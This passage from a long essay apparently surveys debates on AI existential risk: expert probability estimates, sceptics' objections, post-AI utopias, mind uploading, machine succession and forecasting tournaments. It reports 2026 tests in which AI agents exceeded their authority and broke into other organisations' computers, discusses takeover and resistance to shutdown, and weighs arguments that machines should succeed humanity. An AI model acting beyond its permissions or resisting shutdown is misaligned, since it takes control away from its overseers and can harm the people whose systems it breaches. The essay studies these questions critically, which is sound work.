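Soares does not rule out such futures. His examples include a spare asteroid turned into a computer and a zoo run by aliens who have bought copies of human minds. He thinks most people would call many of these outcomes death, and he cares more about losing the rest of the universe. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky compare survival to a miracle cure that saves a poisoned man but leaves him paralysed from the neck down.

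The comparison seems too gloomy for the better cases. If the Earth kept its present share of sunlight, it would get thousands of times as much energy as people use today. The inhabitants could be far richer than we are, and might still raise children and make music. One commenter told Soares that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. To those people, the difference between a well-kept Earth and extinction matters more than almost anything else.

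People spared by a superintelligence would still have no control. Christiano said in his lectures that even a takeover without deaths would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". Such people could only hope that the superintelligence's goals never changed, whereas citizens of the shareholders' country might persuade or replace their rulers if those rulers were human.

### What experts said in 2026

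The argument reached a much wider public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He gave no probability. He was describing what his colleagues believe, and one of them soon confirmed it.

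That colleague was Evan Hubinger, who said that the staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade and said that the company was trying its best, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He considered the risk from present chatbots low, but he worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself. He said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning one.

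In the same week, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate that chance, so he was endorsing 10 per cent as a sensible guess rather than predicting it.

In his statement on joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano said there is "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment. If that happened, he wrote, "most people could die" (quoted in Mint, *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*).

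By November he was saying in his lectures that if companies developed AI by the fastest and easiest route, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the real figure was much lower, but he still saw a high risk within three years. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) relays a summary of his view that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year.

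The 50 per cent estimate is for takeover, not extinction, and applies only to the fastest route, so it isn't directly comparable with Hinton's 10 per cent. If Christiano still believed that half of takeovers would kill billions, the chance of deaths on that scale on that route would be about 25 per cent, and the chance of extinction would be lower.

Yoshua Bengio gave no figure in his statements that year. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that it was "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control, and said such models were on the horizon. He has also called the industry's present course "playing Russian roulette with humanity". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, nevertheless found that today's deployed systems cannot take control of humanity.

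### Klainerman, LeCun and other sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the percentages as gut feelings, a term Hinton has also used for them. LeCun's objection is a good reason not to base a policy on the difference between 10 and 20 per cent, but it applies equally to very low estimates, and it does not address the three premises. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list LeCun as the most sceptical of seven forecasters on timing, because he expected AGI in the 2040s or later. A later date would give people more time to prepare, but it would not make a superintelligence any safer.

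The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human help. Existing systems improve parts of themselves, but people direct the process and set the objectives. He compares building self-improving AI to creating life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can make many of a cell's components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also doubts that a process that optimises a score could invent something like calculus or quantum mechanics, since nobody could have specified beforehand what to score.

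Klainerman is right that success with the parts doesn't guarantee success with the whole. But the first cells formed without anyone understanding them, and AI developers have repeatedly produced abilities they can't explain. A machine might also be dangerous without founding a new science, because existing science is enough to make weapons and break into computers. If he is right overall, superintelligence is further away than Christiano and Coxon think. His essay doesn't examine what goals a superintelligence would have.

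Klainerman says it is irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone, because such predictions present speculation as certainty. This criticism applies much more to MIRI's 90 per cent figure than to Hinton's estimate, which he admits is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their title expresses complete certainty and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. But they still call human extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, a claim that requires great confidence about the goals of machines nobody has built.

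### AI agents that exceeded their authority

In tests during 2026, AI agents repeatedly did things they weren't authorised to do, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. This supports the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour. It also gives some support to the idea that a system will acquire access and resources when they help with its task, since nobody had told the agents to get them that way.

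Breakthrough Journal's sceptical *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Both authors disclaim any expertise in AI, but they are probably right that these events don't require a conscious machine with its own desires. The argument for extinction doesn't require one either, because software that pursues a score by harmful means can do damage whether or not it has a will.

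The incidents don't show that AI would try to rule or kill people. The introduction to Christiano's lectures describes the most serious one as unfolding almost like an attempted takeover, except that the agents had no ambition to take over completely and didn't treat humans as obstacles. The agents were apparently trying to do well in a test, a limited aim that might be satisfied once the test was over. An agent that kept its stolen access after finishing its task, or resisted shutdown when doing so didn't raise its score, would be much stronger evidence for the extinction argument.

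## If it went well, how would people live, and would they stay human?

Many of the people who warn that AI could kill everyone also expect it to make life far better if it doesn't. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks that in five to ten years they could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150.

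### Health and wealth

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these drive more than half of all progress in the field. The gene-editing method CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, but biologists took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Cleverer researchers might have realized this sooner, so he guesses that AI could make such discoveries at ten times today's rate, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others.

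The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports much smaller expectations. In June and July 2026, the institute asked its panel about life expectancy in the United States, which is now 79 years. The median expert expected a gain of almost 16 years by 2100, to 95, with rapid AI progress, and a gain of six years with slow progress. Americans gained about 13 years over the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The panel therefore expects even rapid AI progress to add only slightly more in the 77 years to 2100 than medicine and public health added without it.

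Amodei argues that a lifespan of 150 would continue an existing trend, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He concedes that most of that gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which can't be repeated. A child saved from diphtheria may live another seventy years, but an 85-year-old cured of cancer will probably die of something else within a decade or so. To reach 150, people would have to age more slowly. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen rats' lives by 25 to 50 per cent, and turtles that live for 200 years. These are good evidence that biology sets no fixed limit near 80, but weak evidence that anyone will slow human ageing within ten years. Researchers would also need a reliable early sign that a drug was working, or each trial would take decades.

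The panel was more hopeful about diseases that mostly kill younger people. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many panelists doubted that new drugs would make much difference soon, because most of these deaths occur in poor places with bad clinics.

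In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median forecast for rich countries was growth of 5 per cent a year in 2050, up from about 2 per cent recently. At that rate incomes would double every 14 years, which is fast by historical standards but falls short of wild abundance. The panel put the chance of growth reaching at least 10 per cent at one in ten. It expected little extra growth in poorer countries, partly because AI and robots could bring manufacturing back to rich ones.

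In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be. Amodei is more careful than Altman, calling his own essay a picture of what could happen if everything goes right and admitting that he doesn't know whether it is realistic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later described the arrival of powerful AI as a turbulent rite of passage and thought it deeply unclear whether political systems were mature enough to survive it. Neither Altman nor Amodei estimates how likely the good outcome is, and both run companies that would profit from it.

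### Why happiness might not follow

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not expect longer lives and higher incomes to make people much more satisfied. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0, the worst life possible for them, to 10, the best. The world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely changed in over a decade. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI progressed, and none exceeded 6.1. Some panelists thought the new wealth would not spread widely, or that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose".

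History partly supports them, because the average life rating stayed flat while many poor countries' economies grew quickly. People can also value a technology highly without becoming more satisfied. In experiments in 2019, they wanted about $17,500 a year to give up search engines, yet the world's average rating is still about 5.4.

Ladder scores can miss an improvement, though. If everyone comes to expect good health at 120, a person who has it may still rate his life a 5, because the best life he can imagine has also improved. The forecast also stops in 2040, so it covers at most the early years of the change. It would be badly wrong if Amodei is right about the brain. He expects treatments for depression and everyday anxiety, and thinks moments of joy or inspiration could fill much more of ordinary life. A reliable cure for depression would raise life satisfaction without making anyone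 richer.

But AI may weaken people's relationships. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 68.4 per cent expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9 per cent of superforecasters. Several members of the World Wellbeing Panel (2025), a group of scholars who study what makes lives go well, wrote that convenience matters little compared with the quality of people's relationships. If they are right, AI could make life much more convenient but leave people about as satisfied as before, because they would also lose some friends.

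### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligence arrives safely and serves people well, and asks what they would then live for. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Bostrom distinguishes two problems. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people can still do a lot for themselves. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could solve this if it taught people to enjoy conversation, nature, games and art. In deep redundancy, even leisure needs no effort. Tiny robots could exercise a person's muscles during sleep, and a machine could edit a new language into the brain.

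Bostrom's answer has five parts, which he calls rings of defence (Cuthbertson, *AI and the meaning of life*). People could still feel pleasure. They could have richer experiences, such as understanding quantum physics well enough to find it beautiful. They could do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that require effort, such as climbing Everest. They could also do things for one another that nobody else can do, which is the most promising part for people who want to be needed. For example, someone might value a scarf because a particular friend knitted it, even though a machine can knit a better one.

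In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander considers people who insist on making a real difference to the world. One person could vow to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber someone to save. Alexander finds this gimmicky and thinks rituals work better. For example, if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they could grant her wish.

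The philosopher John Danaher reached a similar conclusion in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that most paid work is bad for the people who do it, so they should welcome its disappearance. He worries more about machines taking over science and other activities through which people change the world, because that would cut the link between what people do and what happens. People could respond by upgrading themselves to keep up with the machines, which he calls a cyborg utopia. Or they could stop trying to keep up and devote themselves to games and communities whose goals they invent, which he calls a virtual utopia.

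Danaher prefers the virtual utopia, partly because cyborgs might still have to compete for work. A virtual utopia needn't involve computers. A chess club is virtual in his sense because checkmate matters only by the players' agreement. Their skill and friendships are still real.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz sets a higher standard, requiring a meaningful life to produce something of value. Nobody could meet it if human effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory of meaning allows this, and doesn't defend that theory against its rivals. Hammerton adds that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning.

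Amodei finds all this less troubling than the problem of how people would support themselves. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them. He enjoys cycling up mountains although others are much faster, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. But people who are outperformed by strangers can still be needed by their neighbours. An average village doctor doesn't mind that there are better doctors in the city, because her patients still need her. They might not if an AI doctor were available in the village too.

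Altman hopes that the jobs of the distant future will look fake to us but feel important to the people doing them, just as many of today's jobs would look fake to a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago but feel important to us. But the farmer would be wrong, because an accountant's clients need their accounts done. Altman's better argument is that people naturally care what other people think and do, and care much less about machines. This is also why some customers might keep paying for human work.

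### Parenting, sport and research

Parenting is a hard case for all these answers, because someone else's welfare depends on it. Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could build a perfect substitute for a parent, so you would be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". His wider point, according to the review in Arena Magazine, is that many activities people think they value for their own sake are also useful, and lose their appeal once they stop being useful. Danaher's virtual utopia doesn't solve the problem of parenting, since a child's health matters whether or not her parents have agreed to care about it.

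Bostrom's argument assumes that a child needs the best care available, whoever provides it. Few people think a couple should hand over their daughter because the neighbours are kinder and better read. At night she wants her own father to sit with her. He can let a machine diagnose her fever and still read her a story himself. The argument is more convincing when refusing a machine's help would do a child more than slight harm. If a machine could prevent nine in ten childhood accidents, parents who refused it would be hard to defend.

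Chace, who writes about AI, adds that parenting could not fill a very long life. Someone who spends 25 years bringing up children gives almost a third of her life to it if she dies at 79, but a sixth if she lives to 150.

Sport fits Danaher's account much better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still play and watch human chess. A climber could hire a helicopter up Everest, but everyone would regard that as cheating. Alexander is less sure that sport would survive complete knowledge of the body. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training what she would lift in two years, people would learn little from a competition except who had missed training. If athletes could buy new bodies, the richest would win.

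Sports clubs could ban altered bodies, as they ban drugs now, but they would have to decide what counted as unaltered when all parents had chosen their children's genes. Some climbers would also want real danger, and Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no machine would rescue them. Alexander asks what should happen to a climber who falls into a crevasse there and shouts that he has changed his mind.

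Researchers would lose more than athletes would. A climber doesn't mind that others have reached the summit before her, but a scientist wants to find out something that nobody knows. Once machines had made every discovery within human reach, she could only study their results or rediscover them. Many people would be content with that, and plenty already learn physics without ever adding to it. It would not satisfy an oncologist who took up research because his mother died of cancer. He wants people to stop dying of it, so an equally difficult puzzle would be no substitute, but he should also be glad if a machine found the cure first.

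### Human character by 2035

Anderson and Rainie (2025), in *Being Human in 2035*, asked technology experts how people would change over a decade of living with AI. They invited more than 2,000, and 301 answered at least one question. The experts expected mostly negative change in nine of twelve traits, including empathy, mental wellbeing, sense of agency, and sense of identity and purpose. They expected mostly positive change in curiosity, decision-making and creativity. Half thought AI would change the essence of being human about equally for better and worse, while 23 per cent thought the change would be mostly for the worse and 16 per cent mostly for the better.

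Anderson and Rainie call the survey non-scientific because they did not use a random sample. It also concerns tools that people use by 2035, so it can only suggest which way people might change in a world where machines do everything. The answers were similar in character in a follow-up by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which runs the surveys. A third of the experts expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI, and 31 per cent expected the reverse. They worried most about the loss of human agency.

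Two of the comments from 2025 concern purpose. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, wrote that children should learn to understand their own motives, above all "the need to be needed by other humans". Nell Watson, who works on AI ethics, warned that virtual pets and even virtual children might offer the emotional rewards of caring for someone without the difficulties. People could then feel needed without anyone depending on them.

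### Merging with machines

People who lacked purpose could also change their own minds so that they no longer wanted it. Bostrom calls a world where people can reshape their bodies and feelings at will a "plastic utopia", and considers the danger that they would turn themselves into passive "pleasure blobs". Such a change would end their dissatisfaction, but their lives would still lack purpose.

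Kurzweil expects people to use such powers to become more capable. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts that microscopic robots will travel through the blood, fight disease and add to the brain's abilities, while implants gradually take over more of a person's thinking. He expected the technology for uploading (transferring a mind to a computer) by 2040. The full merger of humans and computers would follow around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Altman also expects a merger, though a slow one in which many people live much as before and some decide to "plug in".

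The neuroscientist David Linden objects that the gaps between brain cells are too small for Kurzweil's robots to move through. He adds that scientists are collecting data about the brain much faster than they are learning to understand it. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but doubts that even very powerful AI would achieve it in its first ten years.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that people in a world of far more intelligent machines would face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He preferred integration, which would mean merging with the machines. Because neurons are much slower than circuits, he thought people would eventually have to leave their brains behind to keep pace, and he asked whether a person could survive that change.

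Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and starts a perfect copy on a computer. Dave is still sitting in his chair, so the copy must be someone else. If the scan destroyed his brain instead, the copy would be the same, and it is hard to see how killing Dave could turn it into him. If this reasoning is right, a person who uploads himself dies, and the upload is someone else.

Against the first case, Chalmers sets a second in which a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave surely survives the first operation, and none of the later ones seems different enough to kill him. After 100 months he has no brain tissue left, but he seems never to have died. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people could survive this gradual uploading, but much less sure about uploading that destroys the brain all at once.

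Dave would also have to stay conscious, and Chalmers argues that he probably would. If Dave's experience faded while the circuits worked just as his neurons had, he would keep insisting that colours looked as bright as ever even though he barely experienced them. It seems unlikely that a clear-thinking person could be so wrong about his own mind. This is a good argument but not a proof, and no experiment could settle the question, since Dave would give the same answers either way.

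Kurzweil takes the simpler view that a person is a pattern that persists while the body's matter changes. This explains why people survive the constant replacement of their atoms, but it doesn't easily explain the first case, in which Dave and his copy share a pattern and then lead separate lives.

Even if Dave survives, he may not stay human, just as a tadpole that survives as a frog is no longer a tadpole. Circuits that only imitated his neurons would not help him compete with machines. To compete, he would have to think much faster, and perhaps give up sleep, boredom and privacy. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. If a merged mind had the same proportions, its biological part would contribute one second of thought for every 32 years contributed by the machine. This is why Joscha Bach told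 Emerj that people who changed enough to compete would no longer be recognisably human. Even Hanson's brain emulations would face pressure to change.

Kurzweil replies that going beyond their limits is what makes people human. That is fair when the changes serve what a person already cares about, as when a woman improves her memory so that she can recall her children's early years. But a man who removes his affection for his family because rivals without families work longer hours has lost what mattered to him, even if he agreed to every operation.

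Competition is therefore a greater threat to people's humanity than the technology. If people could live well without keeping up, some could merge with machines and others could refuse. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander wonders whether a deep utopia would have its own Amish, who do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn doesn't grow. Such communities would need secure land, so they would depend on whoever controlled the rest of the world.

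### Machines as successors

Some writers would accept a future without any people. Moravec regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children. He wrote in *Robot* that humanity should give them every advantage and bow out once it had nothing more to contribute.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks control of the world will pass to AI or to greatly enhanced humans, and that people should prepare for this without fearing it. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time.

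The first and last steps of this argument are weaker than they look. Governments have agreed to ban biological weapons without a world authority, although those bans are far from perfect. The smartest people seldom run countries, but a superintelligence would have a much larger advantage over everyone else. Being inevitable also would not make succession good. Everyone's death is inevitable, and people still care a great deal about when and how they die.

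Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj, defends succession on moral grounds. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. He doubts that companies racing one another would build one, and wants governments to coordinate first. His view builds on the widely accepted idea that a dog's pain matters even though the dog isn't human. If so, a mind capable of more joy and understanding than any person might matter at least as much as we do.

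Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine meets Faggella's first condition. Even Kurzweil, who expects people to accept machines as conscious, concedes that there is no objective test for consciousness. An AI trained on human writing could describe its feelings movingly whether or not it had any. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. If the builders of such a society wrongly believed their machines were conscious, they would have replaced billions of people who can enjoy life with machines that can't.

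A conscious successor would still have no right to kill anyone. A couple with four children can't take a pensioner's house by force, even if they would enjoy it more. Nor could a few engineers consent to replacement on behalf of eight billion people. Moravec's comparison with children is misleading here, because parents usually die of old age rather than being killed to make room for their children.

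Succession could also happen without violence, if people gradually had fewer children and left the world to machines. This would wrong nobody if people chose it freely. But people who would rather leave the world to grandchildren than to brilliant machines aren't making a mistake about value. Someone can admit that other families are cleverer and kinder than his own and still want his own to continue.

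Accepting machines as heirs doesn't require people to disappear, either. Christiano estimated that sparing humanity would take at most a billionth of a superintelligence's resources. A machine that wiped out humanity to save so little would fail Faggella's test of moral value, so a worthy successor would presumably leave people the Earth. People also have little reason to hurry. If such minds could last for a billion years, spending a century to find out whether they were conscious would delay them by only a ten-millionth of that time.

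## Why do the experts disagree, and how far can their forecasts be trusted?

Experts can agree about roughly when machines will match people and still disagree about what follows. Kurzweil expects it in 2029, and the median answer among AI safety leaders is 2033. But Kurzweil looks forward to the change, while the AI safety leaders put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century at 25 per cent.

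### Do people who expect it sooner expect worse?

Emerj reported that the researchers it interviewed were less optimistic about people's role if they expected the singularity soon, and suggested that a faster change would leave society less time to prepare. That explanation is plausible, but the pattern rests on six answers. Of the three researchers who expected the singularity by 2035, one thought people would have no role, one thought it could go either way and one found it too hard to tell. The two who named a date between 2036 and 2060 thought it could go either way, and the one who named a later date found it too hard to tell. If two of the first three had named dates after 2060, Emerj might have reported the opposite.

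Larger groups allow a rough comparison. The table gives median answers. The superforecasters' date and risk come from different surveys, four years apart.

| Group | Date | Outcome in question | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 2033 (machines could do over 90% of jobs) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | 2042 (HLMI) | AI causes extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 10% |
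| Superforecasters, 2026 (date) and 2022 (risk) | 2047 (AGI, if before 2100) | AI kills a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | About 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | 2050 (AGI, if before 2100) | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress); 10% (rapid) |

The safety leaders give the earliest date and the highest risk, and the AI researchers come second on both. But earlier dates don't always go with higher risk, since the panel's experts expect AGI later than the superforecasters do and see at least as much danger. The four rows also can't establish a trend because their questions differ too much. The safety leaders' figure includes nuclear war and futures in which nobody dies, while the last two rows count only mass death.

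The 2100 deadline also creates some of the pattern, because people who agree about how dangerous human-level AI is can disagree about when it will arrive. Suppose two people think that such AI, once built, has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity within a few decades. One is sure it will arrive in the 2030s, and the other sees only a 40 per cent chance that it will arrive early enough to destroy humanity before 2100. The first would put the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the second would put it at 8 per cent.

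*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) compares each leader's AGI date with their risk estimate. Among the 59 leaders, those with earlier dates tended to see more danger (a correlation of −0.25). But differences in date account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in risk estimates, and chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in twenty. The dates all fell between 2027 and 2045, a range narrow enough to make a stronger relation hard to detect.

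Asking the same people about different speeds gives much clearer evidence. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In 2022, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI when told to assume that AGI, or AI with a similarly large effect, would arrive by 2070. So most forecasters agree that faster progress is more dangerous, but they disagree about how fast AI will progress and how large the danger is to begin with. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell even though their date for HLMI moved earlier.

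Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines. If he is right, an earlier singularity mostly means that longer lives and better minds come sooner. Whether a forecast is good or bad news for people depends less on the date than on what goals the forecaster thinks machines will have and whether people can control them.

### The tournament of 2022

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, first alone and then in teams. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for the best. Forecasts reaching to 2100 could not be checked in time, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

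The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The two groups were much closer on lesser disasters. Experts gave a 20 per cent chance that some catastrophe, from any cause, would kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and superforecasters gave 9 per cent. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a disaster would kill everyone.

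Medians also don't show how far apart individual estimates were. A reader of the survey of safety leaders calculated that the middle 90 per cent of the tournament's estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, leaving out seven people who answered zero.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One explanation is that the discussion was poor. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the organisers spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't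 get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Other participants complained of careless answers, including forecasts that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

The timing was also unlucky. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued online and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.1 per cent,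 and the worried group's was 25 per cent. At the end the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many of those who had changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason.

The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had suggested some of the worried experts, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how experts in general think. But the project is good evidence about why such people disagree, because they had time to work out the reasons.

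Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason, since each group could summarise the other's case well. But a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the claim that began that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission matters because two people who agree about how uncertain each step is can still reach opposite forecasts, depending on whether they think disaster or survival requires many steps. If disaster requires six independent events, each with an even chance, its probability is below 2 per cent, but if survival requires six such events, the probability of disaster is above 98 per cent.

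The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was a finding by an organisation such as METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this finding would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1 to 1 per cent, but they gave it only about a 1 per cent chance. Without it, their estimate would fall to 0.09 per cent. The participants expected one of the strongest cruxes to close just 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert.

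So most of the disagreement was about what would happen after very capable AI arrives, not about what will happen by 2030. The two groups differed on four questions: how long AI would take to go far beyond people, how often it would acquire goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups thought very capable AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the worried group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would exceed human thinking in over 95 per cent of economically important fields.

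The groups' forecasts were much closer over the longer run. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. So despite their 0.12 per cent forecast, the sceptics also expected people to lose their leading role eventually, about four centuries later than the worried group did.

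The institute attributes part of the remaining gap to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both are true, but nobody has seen an event comparable to AI, so the evidence can't show which is the better guide. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and readers of the report debated whether this was a matter of temperament. People who predict a break with the past need longer arguments because they have to explain why it will happen, while people who predict more of the same can point to the record. Still, long arguments about the future have usually been wrong.

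Social ties may matter too. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds.

### What the arguments turn on

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and company heads. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises where each pair first differed.

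On existential risk, claims about cause and effect accounted for 40 per cent of these points of disagreement, forecasts for 26 per cent, current facts for 19 per cent and values for 11 per cent. Current facts had a smaller share here than among the premises, where they made up nearly 39 per cent. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they expect different things from AI. LeCun expects it to improve gradually and good AI systems to contain bad ones, as filters block spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks a single failure could be final.

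Disagreements about jobs were even more often about forecasts, which accounted for nearly half of them. The main dispute was whether new work would replace the old, as it has before. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where some guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, though the sample was too small to be sure. If that pattern holds, evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute about survival and livelihood, but perhaps not the one about purpose.

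Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the later steps also relied on language models, which had to infer speakers' values when they were left unstated, as they often were. The finding is more credible because the 22 forecasters also disagreed mainly about how the world works, even though they had weeks to bring out hidden differences of value.

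Some experts may disagree because they don't know the arguments for existential risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is a central premise of the argument that AI could cause human extinction.

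People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and only about one in ten of those Field contacted replied, so the survey doesn't establish that ignorance keeps researchers calm. The public event at Harvard offers a more direct test, because the audience answered before and after hearing Soares present his case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60 per cent of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Learning the arguments can thus raise people's concern, at least immediately afterwards. The unworried experts might still not change their minds if they read more, since the sceptics in the institute's project read a great deal and didn't.

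### How earlier forecasts turned out

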